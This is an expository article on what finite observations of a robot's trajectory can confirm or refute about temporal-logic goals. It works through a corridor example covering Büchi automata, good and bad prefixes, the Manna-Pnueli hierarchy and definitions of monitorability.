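# What finite observations can show about a robot's infinite-horizon intent

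## How can a robot's intent be a statement about an endless run?

Anschel and Keren (2026), in *WoRD*, define intent inference, often called goal recognition, as inferring an agent's intended goal from its observed behaviour. A robot's goal may be a place on a map or a standing task with no natural last step, such as patrolling a building. To cover both kinds in one language, roboticists write goals as formulas of temporal logic, a logic for statements whose truth depends on how events unfold over time. Such a formula describes a *run*, the infinite sequence of places that the robot visits. An observer only ever sees a *trajectory*, the finite part of the run so far. A long enough trajectory can settle whether the run meets some goals, but for other goals no trajectory can, however long it is.

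### Who watches, and why

A robot's operator normally knows its goal, having set it, but anyone else has to infer it. Yin, Lu and Mou (2025), in *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics*, give the examples of self-driving cars, service robots and surveillance drones, which have to share space with people and machines whose plans they do not know. Intruding drones near airports and spacecraft that manoeuvre for unknown purposes give no signal of their plans. Yan, Kashima and colleagues (2026), in *Attack-Aware Intrusion Risk Monitoring for Aerial Surveillance via Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic*, add that an unauthorised drone may approach restricted airspace on purpose or by accident. Whoever guards the airspace has to assess the risk in either case.

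A common reason to infer a robot's intent is to avoid a collision, which requires predicting where the robot will be in a few seconds. Extrapolating from its recent motion works until the robot turns. A robot driving straight down a corridor may be about to enter a side room, and which room it enters depends on its task. *Predictive Runtime Monitoring for Mobile Robots using Logic-Based Bayesian Intent Inference* (Yoon and Sankaranarayanan, 2021) therefore infers the intent first and forecasts positions from it.

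Monitoring a robot's intent can also be useful when its goal is public, because an operator may want to check that the robot is keeping to its mission. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan (2023), in *Temporal Logic-Based Intent Monitoring for Mobile Robots*, list detecting failures and deviations among the uses of their method. Their example is a chef in the video game *Overcooked*. A few steps make it plain that the chef is walking to the oven, but over a longer stretch the chef may be going back and forth between the oven and a work station. An observer who predicts only the next destination will miss that pattern.

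### The map and the run

A formula about movement needs a map, and *Optimal Path Planning under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Smith, Tůmová and colleagues, 2010) uses a weighted transition system, which is a finite graph of cells. It includes a starting cell, a list of the moves the robot can make from one cell to another, and a positive weight for each move. It also has a set of labels, such as "upload site" or "charging station", and a function that assigns each cell the labels that hold there. Most cells in a typical map have no labels.

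Smith and colleagues also require every cell to have at least one move out of it. The robot can therefore always take another step, so every trajectory is the beginning of some infinite run.

Formulas refer to labels, not cells, so whether a run satisfies a formula depends on the sequence of label sets along the run, which the literature calls a word. In *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) record the labels each time they change, and mention that others read them cell by cell or at fixed time intervals. The choice matters because, if one records only changes, a robot that parks in a room forever produces a finite word. Reading the labels at every step, whether or not they have changed, avoids this.

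The following map is small enough to work through by hand.

```
                              [h]
                               |
[b:0]--1--2--3--4--5--6--7--8--9--[a:10]
```

A corridor has eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10. Cell 0 is the dock, labelled b, and cell 10 is the lab, labelled a. A hazard room, labelled h, opens off cell 9. The robot starts at cell 5 and can move between neighbouring cells in either direction at a cost of 1 per move. It can wait only in the three labelled rooms, where each step of waiting also costs 1. Moving back and forth between cells 4 and 5 forever counts as a run, even though it is pointless.

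### Eventually, always, and the two together

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, uses the labels as its basic statements. It combines the ordinary connectives *not* (¬), *and* (∧) and *or* (∨) with operators about time. Robotics mostly uses two of these operators. The formula ◇a, "eventually a", is true of a run if the robot is in a at some step. The formula □a, "always a", is true if the robot is in a at every step. Each operator can be defined from the other, since "always a" means "never not a", or □a = ¬◇¬a. Many papers write F and G for ◇ and □.

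The operators can be nested, and their order matters. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) explains □◇a as "a is true infinitely often". If a means that the robot is in the lab, the formula requires that for every step i there is a step j ≥ i at which the robot is in the lab. This rules out finitely many visits, because no such j would exist for the step i just after the last visit.

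Reversing the operators in □◇a reverses the order of "for every" and "there is". The formula ◇□a requires some step i such that the robot is in a at every step j ≥ i. The robot must eventually enter the lab and never leave again, but there is no deadline for its final arrival. Logicians call □◇a a *recurrence* formula and ◇□a a *persistence* formula. Tumova and colleagues associate recurrence with periodic surveillance, and persistence with stability, as when a system settles and stays settled.

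Here, then, are four intents that the robot in the corridor might have:

- ◇a: reach the lab at some point, and afterwards do anything at all.
- □◇a: keep coming back to the lab forever.
- ◇□a: end up in the lab and stay there.
- ◇a ∧ □¬h: reach the lab, and never enter the hazard room, either before or after.

The table shows which of these formulas hold on five runs, all starting from cell 5.

| Run | ◇a | □◇a | ◇□a | ◇a ∧ □¬h |
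|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the lab, then waits there forever | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| To the lab, then back and forth between dock and lab forever | yes | yes | no | yes |
| To the lab once, then to the dock, then waits there forever | yes | no | no | yes |
| Into the hazard room, then to the lab, then waits there forever | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Straight to the dock, then waits there forever | no | no | no | no |

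The first three formulas can be ordered by strength. Any run that satisfies ◇□a also satisfies □◇a, because a robot that eventually stays in the lab forever is there infinitely often. Any run that satisfies □◇a also satisfies ◇a. A robot that never leaves the lab satisfies □◇a, so the formula doesn't require the robot to go away and come back. Requiring it to leave between visits takes a stronger formula, such as □◇a ∧ □◇b.

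The run in the first row satisfies all four formulas, so even an observer who could see the whole endless run would not learn from the formulas alone which of the four the robot was pursuing. An intent is a goal that the robot has, and the formula only specifies which runs would achieve it.

Formulas are useful mainly because English is less precise than it looks. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) considers the requirement that a robot visit the kitchen and the office, which leaves open whether the order matters. Suppose the kitchen has to come first. An expert might mistakenly write ◇(kitchen ∧ ◇office), which a robot can satisfy by going to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again. The formula is precise enough for this mistake to be found, and correcting it takes an extra clause that keeps the robot out of the office until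 it has been in the kitchen.

### Why "forever"?

No robot will ever complete an infinite run. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan (2023) acknowledge that infinite horizons look unnatural at first, since all the data are finite. They argue that common robot tasks have horizons long enough to justify treating them as never-ending. This defence is modest, and several other considerations support it.

People already state missions this way. Menghi and colleagues collected 245 mission requirements from the robotics literature and compiled a catalogue of 22 recurring patterns, each with a template in temporal logic. The "visit" pattern uses ◇ for each location, "global avoidance" uses □¬, and "patrolling" uses □◇. One requirement behind the patrolling pattern has a robot patrol a site and check valve levers and dial gauges at four checkpoints, to decide whether some machines need to be shut down. It specifies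 no final round. Smith and colleagues considered a similar job, in which a robot repeatedly gathers data at some places on a road network and uploads it at others.

A large number is a poor substitute for "infinitely often" because any particular number would be arbitrary. A patrol of a thousand rounds and a patrol of a thousand and one are formally different goals, and no operator means either. A large number also makes the formula clumsier. Menghi and colleagues' template for "at least n visits" nests one "eventually" inside another n times, so the formula for a thousand visits is a thousand layers deep, whereas □◇a has three symbols.

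An infinite horizon can also include robots that stop. Pucella notes in *The Finite and the Infinite in Temporal Logic* that it is often acceptable to model a system that terminates by repeating its final state forever. In the corridor, a robot repeats its final state by waiting in a labelled room. A robot that delivers something to the lab and switches off there has the run 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 10, 10, and so on.

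Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, argue against using logics whose formulas apply to finite sequences for monitoring, even though observations are finite. Those logics treat the sequence as complete, but the robot keeps going after the observation stops. If a trajectory has not yet reached the lab, such a logic would count it as a failure of ◇a, although the robot may still reach the lab later.

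Under this idealisation, total cost cannot be used to choose between runs in the corridor, because each step costs 1 and every endless run has an infinite total. Smith and colleagues instead minimise the longest gap that keeps recurring between consecutive visits to a chosen kind of place. Formally, if t₁, t₂, … are the times of those visits, the cost of the run is the limit superior of tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ. A robot that has to visit both lab and dock infinitely often cannot get this below 20 for the lab, since it must keep making the trip of ten moves each way. An inefficient first hour would not change the cost, because the limit superior ignores any finite beginning.

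### Büchi automata

The standard way to compute with an LTL formula is to turn it into a Büchi automaton. This machine has a finite set of states, one of them initial and some of them *accepting*. At each step of the robot, it reads a set of labels and follows a transition that those labels allow. An ordinary finite automaton accepts an input if it finishes in an accepting state. An infinite input has no end, so a Büchi automaton instead accepts if it passes through some accepting state infinitely often. For every LTL formula there is a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the words that satisfy it. Its size can be exponential in the length of the formula, though Tumova and colleagues remark that in practice it is usually much smaller.

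The automata for the corridor are tiny. The one for ◇a has two states. It stays in the first until it reads a, then moves to the second, which is accepting, and remains there forever. The automaton for ◇a ∧ □¬h needs a third, non-accepting state, which it enters on reading h and never leaves. The one for □◇a also has two states, but it moves to the accepting state whenever it reads a and to the other state whenever it reads anything else. If a robot patrols forever, this automaton keeps moving between the two states and accepts. If the robot visits the lab a million times and then stays at the dock forever, the automaton does not accept, because it enters its accepting state only finitely many times.

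◇□a is harder to handle because its automaton has to be *nondeterministic*, meaning that a state can have more than one transition for the same label, so one word can have many paths through the automaton. The automaton accepts if at least one of those paths visits an accepting state infinitely often. The first state loops on every label and also has a transition on a to an accepting state, whose only transition is a loop on a. A path that moves to the accepting state too early gets stuck when the robot next leaves the lab. If the robot eventually settles in the lab for good, a path that moves after the final arrival stays in the accepting state forever, so the automaton accepts.

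No deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly the runs that satisfy ◇□a. Suppose one did, and the robot goes to the lab and waits. If it waited forever, the run would satisfy ◇□a, so the automaton must reach an accepting state after some finite wait. At that moment, the robot steps out to cell 9, comes straight back and waits again. By the same reasoning, the automaton must reach an accepting state again after another finite wait, and the robot then steps out again. The robot repeats this forever. Because the automaton is deterministic, its path on the whole run is these stretches joined together, so it passes through accepting states infinitely often and accepts the run. But the robot leaves the lab infinitely often, which violates ◇□a.

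A robot can still plan for an endless goal. Its planner can track the robot's cell and the automaton's state as a pair, and there are only finitely many pairs. An accepting run must therefore return to some accepting pair over and over, so the planner needs only a path to that pair and a loop back to it. Tumova and colleagues call this path and loop a lasso. For the patrol between lab and dock, the lasso is five moves from cell 5 to the lab, then a loop of twenty moves down to the dock and back. These twenty-five moves, with an instruction to repeat the last twenty, describe the whole endless run. The planner has this description, but someone standing in the corridor sees only the moves made so far.

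## Why can no finite trajectory settle some goals?

Someone who has watched the robot for an hour knows exactly how its run began, but not how it will continue. That is sometimes enough to judge a formula. If the robot has already been in the lab, ◇a is true whatever it does next. But the truth of □◇a depends entirely on the rest of the run, however long the observer watches.

### Good prefixes, bad prefixes and three verdicts

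A *good prefix* for a formula is a trajectory after which every continuation satisfies the formula, and a *bad prefix* is one after which every continuation violates it. In the corridor, the trajectory 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 is a good prefix for ◇a because it ends in the lab, and 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, h is a bad prefix for □¬h because it ends in the hazard room. The terms come from Kupferman and Vardi, whose *Model checking of safety properties* uses bad prefixes to search a system for errors.

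Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, turn these definitions into a verdict with three possible values:

- *true*, if the trajectory is a good prefix for the formula;
- *false*, if it is a bad prefix;
- *inconclusive*, if some continuations satisfy the formula and others violate it.

No trajectory gets more than one verdict, because every trajectory has at least one continuation, and no continuation can both satisfy and violate the formula.

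Bauer and colleagues argue that a monitor, a program that reads a trajectory step by step and reports a verdict, would mislead if its only verdicts were "true" and "false". Their example is a program that must finish initialising before it starts any parallel threads. If a thread starts first, the program has broken the rule, and if initialisation finishes first, it has met the rule for good. Until one of these happens, the program has not broken the rule but still could, so the monitor should not report "true".

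Bollig (2026) proves in *Runtime Verification* that the verdicts "true" and "false" are permanent. Each further step only narrows the set of possible continuations, so if all of them satisfied the formula before the step, all of them still do afterwards. An "inconclusive" verdict can later become "true" or "false". It describes what the observer has seen so far, and Amjad and colleagues prefer to treat it as the absence of a truth value. The complete run either satisfies or violates the formula, even if nobody ever finds out which.

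### Goals that a trajectory can settle in one direction

A finite trajectory can confirm ◇a but can never refute it. Even if the robot has stayed out of the lab for a year, it is at most ten moves away and could still go there tomorrow. A single step into the hazard room refutes □¬h, but no finite trajectory can confirm it, because the robot is always within ten moves of that room.

A finite trajectory refutes "never h" (□¬h) exactly when it confirms "eventually h" (◇h), because each goal is the negation of the other. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Bauer, 2010) states the general rule that the bad prefixes of a goal are exactly the good prefixes of its negation.

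### Two ways to continue any trajectory

In 2021, Yoon and Sankaranarayanan wrote that an observer cannot infer from any finite sequence of cells whether an intent such as □◇a or ◇□a holds. They reasoned that infinitely many steps remain, so a robot with the intent □◇a can delay its first visit to a for any finite number of steps. This explains why an absence of visits does not refute □◇a, but a full argument must also show that many visits do not confirm it.

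Take any finite trajectory in the corridor. It may contain a thousand visits to the lab or none. It ends in some cell, and from that cell the robot can do either of two things:

1. walk to the lab and wait there forever;
2. walk to the dock and wait there forever.

Either walk takes at most ten moves. If the robot takes the first, it stays in the lab once it arrives, so □◇a is true of the run. If it takes the second, it never enters the lab again, so its total number of visits is finite and □◇a is false. The trajectory is therefore neither a good prefix nor a bad one. The same reasoning applies to every finite trajectory, because it requires only that the trajectory end somewhere on the map, so the verdict on □◇a is always inconclusive.

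The same two continuations show that no finite trajectory settles ◇□a, because waiting in the lab forever satisfies it and waiting at the dock forever violates it. Nor can a finite trajectory establish that □◇a and ◇□a agree about the run, because the robot could walk back and forth between the dock and the lab forever, which would make □◇a true and ◇□a false.

A third goal of this kind is common in software, where engineers often require that every request eventually be answered. In the corridor, suppose the robot picks up a sample whenever it is at the dock and has to bring each sample to the lab. The formula □(b → ◇a) means that whenever the robot is at the dock, it is in the lab at some later step. If the robot ends up waiting in the lab, every visit to the dock has a later visit to the lab, and the formula is true. If it ends up waiting at the dock, the last samples never arrive, and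 the formula is false. Amjad and colleagues prove the general case in the same way, by showing that any trajectory can be followed by an endless series of answers, which would satisfy the formula, or by an endless series of unanswered requests, which would violate it.

The word "eventually" sets no deadline, so however many moves have passed since a sample's pickup, a later delivery could still satisfy the goal. If each sample had to reach the lab within twenty moves of its pickup, an observer could refute the goal after seeing twenty moves without a delivery.

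### "There is" and "for every"

Philosophers of science have studied this problem for generalisations about nature. In *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, Genin and Kelly (2017) consider an inquirer who sees an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time. They call a hypothesis verifiable if some method eventually concludes that it is true when it is, and never does so when it is false. "A 0 appears at some stage" is verifiable, because the inquirer can wait for a 0 before announcing it. "A 0 appears at every stage" is not verifiable, because however many 0s the inquirer has seen, a later digit could be a 1. It is refutable, though, because a single 1 would show that it is false.

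The formula ◇a, which means that the robot is in the lab at some step, has the first form. A single step in the lab proves it. The formula □¬h has the second form. It means that the robot is outside the hazard room at every step, so a single step inside that room disproves it.

In □◇a the two quantifiers alternate: for every step i there is a step j ≥ i at which the robot is in the lab. Refuting the formula requires a step after which the robot never visits the lab, and no finite trajectory can establish that because it is a claim about every later step. A finite trajectory can't confirm the formula either, because every step of the infinite run needs a visit at or after it, and the trajectory contains one only for steps up to the last visit so far.

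The formula ◇□a reverses the order of the operators, which swaps the difficulties of confirming and refuting it. To confirm it, an observer would have to show that the robot stays in the lab forever from a particular step onward, which is again a claim about every later step. To refute it, the observer would have to rule out every candidate for that step. Each sighting of the robot outside the lab rules out all the candidates up to that moment, but infinitely many remain.

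The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) illustrates ◇□a with swans. One hypothesis is that all but finitely many swans are white, and the other is that all but finitely many are black. After we see 100 white swans and 50 black ones, either group could be the exceptions. No finite number of observations can contradict either hypothesis.

| Formula | What it requires | Can a trajectory confirm it? | Can a trajectory refute it? |
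|---|---|---|---|
| ◇a | there is a step in the lab | yes, by reaching the lab | no |
| □¬h | every step is outside the hazard room | no | yes, by entering the hazard room |
| □◇a | for every step, there is a later one in the lab | no | no |
| ◇□a | there is a step after which every step is in the lab | no | no |
| □(b → ◇a) | for every step at the dock, there is a later one in the lab | no | no |

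### Why a longer wait does not help

When the verdict on ◇a is inconclusive, an observer has reason to keep watching, because the robot may enter the lab at any moment and settle the matter. Watching longer brings the observer no closer to a verdict on □◇a, because a finite trajectory of any length can be continued in one way that satisfies the goal and another that violates it.

Bauer and colleagues call a trajectory *ugly* if it is neither good nor bad and no further steps can make it either. For □◇a, every trajectory is ugly, including the one that consists only of the starting cell. Their monitor for such a formula has a single state and always outputs "inconclusive". They tried their construction on 97 formulas from a survey of specifications for real systems, and for 43 of them they got this useless monitor. Fischer (2025), in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, calls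 the result unavoidable but unsatisfactory, because one purpose of LTL was to have a single language for all these goals.

Sometimes a monitor can reach a verdict only at one particular step. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) gives the example "p holds at the second step, or p holds infinitely often". If p holds at the second step, the formula is true and monitoring can stop. If it does not, the formula is true only if p holds infinitely often, which no finite number of later observations can settle. An observer with an inconclusive verdict should therefore check whether any continuation could change it before deciding to wait.

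A million visits to the lab prove that the robot visits at least a million times, but not that it visits infinitely often. Amjad and colleagues point out that for each number n, a finite trajectory can confirm the goal "at least n visits", and that "infinitely often" is the conjunction of all these goals. After a million visits, the observer has confirmed a million of them, and infinitely many remain.

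Watching a robot follow the same loop fifty times does not show that it will follow the loop forever, either. A planner can describe an endless patrol as a path followed by a loop, but Bauer and colleagues warn against inferring an endless patrol from repeated behaviour. An observer usually sees only part of a system's state, so a return to the same visible state does not guarantee the same behaviour afterwards. The robot in cell 5 looks the same on its fiftieth round as on its first, but its program may contain a counter that now reads 50 and an instruction to stop at that number.

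Fifty rounds may still be good evidence of what the robot is *trying* to do. The proof concerns whether □◇a is true of the run and does not establish how strongly a trajectory can support a belief about the robot's intent. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan conflate these two questions in their remark about what an observer can "infer".

### A one-way door

The proof assumes that, after every trajectory, the map allows the robot either to keep visiting the lab forever or to stay away from it forever. Much of the theory makes a stronger assumption. Bollig describes the classical setting as one in which the monitor treats the system as a complete black box, so any sequence of labels could come next. The corridor is more restrictive, since the robot cannot jump from the dock to the lab in one step, but it still allows both continuations.

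If the lab instead has a one-way door, the robot can enter from cell 9 but can never leave. Once inside, it can only wait, so every continuation keeps it in the lab forever. The trajectory 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 then becomes a good prefix for □◇a and ◇□a as well as for ◇a. On this map, the three formulas are true of exactly the same runs. A trajectory still cannot refute any of them, because a robot outside the lab can always go in later.

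A one-way door elsewhere has the opposite effect. Suppose the lab door is normal again, but the robot can pass from cell 5 to cell 4 and not back. If its first move is to cell 4, it can no longer reach the lab, so that one move refutes ◇a, □◇a and ◇□a. Because the hazard room is now out of reach too, the move also confirms □¬h, which no trajectory could do on the original map. Even with both one-way doors in place, the observer may never be able to confirm or refute □◇a, because the robot can pace between cells 5 and 6 forever without going through either door.

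Whether a prefix is good or bad therefore depends on which runs are possible. Genin and Kelly likewise define a hypothesis as verifiable or refutable relative to the possibilities that the inquirer takes seriously. The fewer the possibilities, the more an observer can settle. But a verdict that depends on the door is only as reliable as the observer's information about the door. If the latch is broken, a robot that enters the lab can leave again, and the verdict "true" on ◇□a may be wrong. Monitors that use a model of the robot's behaviour to rule out continuations can also give wrong verdicts if the model is wrong.

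### When two open questions have a certain answer

The formula □◇a ∨ ◇□¬a requires that the robot either visit the lab infinitely often or, from some time on, never visit it again. No finite trajectory can confirm either half. In particular, it can't confirm the second, because the robot can always walk to the lab and stay there. Yet the verdict on the whole formula is "true" before the robot has moved, because every run satisfies it. A robot that does not visit the lab infinitely often visits it only finitely many times, and after the last visit it never returns.

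Amjad and colleagues use this example to show that checking each half of a disjunction separately cannot determine what a finite trajectory confirms about the whole. The formula □◇a ∨ □◇b requires infinitely many visits to the lab or infinitely many to the dock. Both halves are again inconclusive after every finite trajectory, but here the disjunction is inconclusive too, since the robot could stay in the lab forever or pace between cells 4 and 5 forever. Two inconclusive halves therefore give a true disjunction in the first example and an inconclusive one in the second.

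A monitor that checks the two halves separately and then combines their verdicts will therefore miss some verdicts it could have given. It can also miss refutations. The conjunction □◇a ∧ ◇□¬a is false of every run, although no finite trajectory refutes either half. An observer could reject it as the robot's intent before seeing any moves, because it is impossible to achieve.

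## Which goals can be confirmed or refuted in finite time?

Each goal in the corridor has so far needed its own argument. In 1990 the computer scientists Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli published a classification that covers every goal LTL can express. It starts from a yes-or-no test that an observer can apply to a finite trajectory.

### Six classes from one kind of test

Suppose the test is whether the robot is in the lab at the end of the trajectory. An observer who applies it after every step of an endless run gets an endless series of passes and fails. One could require of that series:

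- at least one pass, which is ◇a;
- a pass every time, which is □a;
- infinitely many passes, which is □◇a;
- passes all but finitely many times, which is ◇□a.

Manna and Pnueli call the four resulting classes *guarantee*, *safety*, *recurrence* and *persistence*. A formula is in the recurrence class, for example, if, for some test, a run satisfies the formula exactly when infinitely many of its trajectories pass. *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026) describes recurrence and persistence in this way and adds two classes of combinations. *Obligation* formulas combine safety and guarantee formulas using "and", "or" and "not", and *reactivity* formulas combine recurrence and persistence formulas in the same way.

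The test may depend on the whole trajectory, not just its endpoint. For the delivery goal □(b → ◇a), which requires every sample from the dock to reach the lab, the test is whether the robot has delivered everything it has picked up so far. If some sample never arrives, the test fails at every step after its pickup. If every sample arrives, the test passes at infinitely many steps. The delivery goal is therefore a recurrence formula, like □◇a.

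| Class | Example in the corridor | What a finite trajectory can show about the example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | □¬h: never enter the hazard room | every violation, no satisfaction |
| Guarantee | ◇a: reach the lab | every satisfaction, no violation |
| Obligation | ◇a ∧ □¬h: reach the lab and never enter the hazard room | some violations, no satisfaction |
| Recurrence | □◇a: keep coming back to the lab | nothing |
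| Persistence | ◇□a: end up in the lab for good | nothing |
| Reactivity | □◇b → □◇a: if the robot keeps returning to the dock, it keeps returning to the lab | nothing |

The last column describes the examples, not the classes, because the larger classes contain the smaller ones. The formula ◇a is also a recurrence formula and a persistence formula. If the test is "has the robot been in the lab yet?", then once a trajectory passes, all its extensions pass too, so it makes no difference whether the formula requires one pass, infinitely many, or all but finitely many. Some recurrence formulas therefore have good or bad prefixes. For example, any trajectory that enters the hazard room is a bad prefix for □◇a ∧ □¬h, "patrol the lab and never enter the hazard room".

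The table covers every LTL formula. *Efficient Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic* (2023) recounts the theorem that every LTL formula is equivalent to a reactivity formula. Nesting "always" and "eventually" more deeply does not keep producing harder kinds of goal. For instance, ◇□◇a means the same as □◇a.

Adding a deadline can move a goal into an easier class. With a limit of twenty moves, the delivery goal becomes a safety formula instead of a recurrence formula. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) makes the same point about any requirement that each b be followed by a c within a bounded time interval.

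### Guarantee and liveness

Computer scientists usually contrast safety with *liveness*, which is easy to confuse with guarantee. Leslie Lamport introduced safety and liveness informally in 1977. A safety property means that something bad never happens, and a liveness property means that something good eventually does. Amjad and colleagues remark that one could take guarantee as a formal version of Lamport's liveness. But under the standard definition, which Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave in 1985, a goal is a liveness property if every finite trajectory has some continuation that satisfies it, or in other words if the goal has no bad prefix.

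Guarantee is about confirmation, since every run that satisfies a guarantee formula has a good prefix. Liveness only rules out refutation. A goal can have either property without the other:

- ◇a is both, since arriving in the lab confirms it and no delay refutes it.
- □◇a is a liveness property but not a guarantee, since no trajectory settles it either way.
- "Be in the lab within ten moves" is a guarantee but not a liveness property, since ten moves without a visit refute it.
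- □¬h is neither.

Some liveness properties, such as ◇a, are useful to monitor, unlike the delivery goal. According to Bauer, a monitor can never reach a verdict on a liveness property that has no good prefix.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every goal is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. In their proof, the safety part contains every run that has no bad prefix for the goal, and the liveness part contains every run that satisfies the goal or has a bad prefix.

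A run in both parts satisfies the goal, because it has no bad prefix, and the liveness part contains only runs that satisfy the goal or have a bad prefix. Conversely, a run that satisfies the goal is in both parts. The safety part is a safety property because any run outside it has a bad prefix, and every continuation of that prefix is also outside it. The liveness part is a liveness property because every finite trajectory has a continuation in it. If the trajectory is not a bad prefix, some continuation satisfies the goal, and if it is a bad prefix, all its continuations are in the liveness part by construction.

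For "patrol the lab and never enter the hazard room", the safety part is □¬h, and the construction gives □◇a ∨ ◇h as the liveness part. This liveness part looks odd because any run that enters the hazard room satisfies it. The safety part excludes those runs, so □◇a would also work as the liveness part, which shows that the decomposition is not unique.

The safety part has the same bad prefixes as the original goal, so it contains everything that an observer could refute. For □◇a alone, the safety part is true of every trajectory, so there is nothing to refute. Amjad and colleagues prove a corresponding theorem for confirmation, which states that every goal is the disjunction of a guarantee property and a property that no trajectory can confirm. They checked their proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies proofs.

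### Distance between runs

Alpern and Schneider's proof used topology, the branch of mathematics that studies closeness and limits. Two runs count as close if they agree for a long time before they differ. Amjad and colleagues set the distance between two different runs to 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of steps on which they agree before they first differ. Suppose two robots go from cell 5 to the lab, where one waits and the other immediately turns back. Their runs agree on the six cells 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and then differ, so the distance between them is 2⁻⁶, or 1/64.

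The runs within a small distance of a given run are those that begin with the same long trajectory. These are exactly the runs an observer cannot yet tell apart after seeing that trajectory.

A set of runs is *open* if, for every run in it, all runs within some distance of that run are also in the set. The set of runs that satisfy a formula is therefore open when each of them begins with a good prefix, a trajectory whose continuations all satisfy the formula. This makes the open sets the guarantee properties. A set is *closed* if its complement is open. The negation of a guarantee property is a safety property, so the closed sets are the safety properties. Liveness properties are the *dense* sets, which contain runs arbitrarily close to every run.

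A safety property is a closed set of runs, so it contains all its limits. The goal ◇a fails this test. For each number n, there is a run in which the robot paces between cells 4 and 5 for n rounds, then walks to the lab and stays. All these runs satisfy ◇a, but as n grows they converge to the run in which the robot paces forever, which violates ◇a. The set of runs that satisfy ◇a is therefore not closed, and someone observing the endless pacing never sees a moment at which the goal has definitely failed.

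Every goal also has a boundary, which is the set of runs on which the verdict stays inconclusive forever. The boundary of ◇a is the set of runs that never reach the lab, while the boundary of □◇a is the set of all possible runs.

Topology also explains why "infinitely often" behaves differently from "at least n times". A finite intersection of open sets is always open, but an infinite intersection need not be. The goal "at least n visits to the lab" is open for every n, but the intersection of all these goals, □◇a ("infinitely many visits to the lab"), is not open.

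### Reaching the lab while avoiding the hazard room

Many robot missions combine a destination with something to avoid. For example, ◇a ∧ □¬h requires the robot to reach the lab eventually and never enter the hazard room. This formula has bad prefixes, since a step into the hazard room refutes it. It has no good prefix, because even a robot that has reached the lab safely and waited there for a year can still walk to the hazard room in two moves.

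A robot that goes to the lab and waits there forever satisfies the formula, but its run has no good prefix, so the formula is not a guarantee formula. It is not a safety formula either. A robot that paces between cells 4 and 5 forever stays out of both rooms and violates the formula because it never reaches the lab. But no finite part of its pacing is a bad prefix, because the robot could still go to the lab later. The formula is an obligation formula because it joins a guarantee formula to a safety formula.

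Both runs lie on the boundary of the goal, so an observer would get the verdict "inconclusive" forever, although one robot carries out its mission and the other does not. The verdict on the whole formula is also the same whether or not a robot has already been in the lab, even though a robot that has been there has only □¬h left to fulfil.

In *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019) take as their opening example a goal of the same form: failure never occurs, and success eventually does. They too find that it is neither safety nor guarantee, and that researchers disagree about whether it is monitorable. They conclude that a monitor can recognise some violations and some satisfactions of it, but not all of either. They are right about the violations, but the claim about satisfactions must be a slip, because a failure could follow any finite trajectory,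 even a successful one.

### What "monitorable" means

Researchers broadly agree that a goal is monitorable if a monitor for it could be of some use, but they disagree about how much use. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* still reports several competing definitions in 2026. Part of the disagreement comes from a 2006 definition by Pnueli and Zaks, under which a goal is monitorable after a given trajectory if some extension of that trajectory confirms or refutes the goal. Aceto and colleagues point out that a definition for the goal alone can require this of *some* trajectory or of *every* trajectory. Researchers more often attribute the "every" version to Pnueli and Zaks, although Aceto and colleagues think the "some" version is closer to what Pnueli and Zaks meant.

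Amjad and colleagues put the main definitions in order. Each class in the table below contains all those beneath it, and each class's example belongs to that class but not to the next one down.

| Class | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly monitorable | at least one trajectory is a good or bad prefix | the robot reaches the dock before the lab, or visits the lab infinitely often |
| No ugly prefix | every trajectory can still lead to a verdict | □◇a ∧ □¬h |
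| Obligation | the goal combines safety and guarantee goals | ◇a ∧ □¬h |
| Safety or guarantee | every violation has a bad prefix, or every satisfaction has a good one | ◇a |
| Strongly monitorable | every run leads to a verdict | be in the lab within ten moves |

The goal □◇a is not even weakly monitorable. The example in the first row adds an alternative, reaching the dock before the lab. The combined goal has a good prefix, such as the robot's walk from cell 5 straight to the dock. No finite trajectory refutes the combined goal, because the robot could always still visit the lab infinitely many times.

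Amjad and colleagues call a goal *good monitorable* if it has a good prefix and *bad monitorable* if it has a bad prefix, apart from trivial cases. The example in the first row is only good monitorable, and its negation is only bad monitorable. A goal is weakly monitorable exactly when it is good monitorable, bad monitorable, or both.

If the robot in the first row goes to the lab before the dock, the first alternative has failed and the goal depends only on □◇a. The trajectory is then called ugly, because no further steps can confirm or refute the goal. The stricter definition, from Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, excludes any goal for which this can happen.

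The goal "patrol the lab and never enter the hazard room" meets the stricter definition, which requires only that a verdict remain possible. The robot could always enter the hazard room, which would refute the goal, but no finite observation can confirm it. Meeting the definition is a weak assurance, because if the robot stays out of the hazard room, the observer never gets a verdict and can never learn whether it will keep patrolling.

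That patrol goal is not an obligation goal either. On runs that avoid the hazard room, it is equivalent to □◇a, which no combination of safety and guarantee goals can express. Amjad and colleagues construct a mirror image of this example by taking any goal that is not an obligation and adding "or c occurs", where c is a new event. No prefix is ugly, because c could still occur and confirm the goal, but the new goal is still not an obligation, because on runs without c it is equivalent to the original. Bauer reports that Falcone and colleagues first concluded that the goals with no ugly prefix were exactly the obligation goals, and later corrected this.

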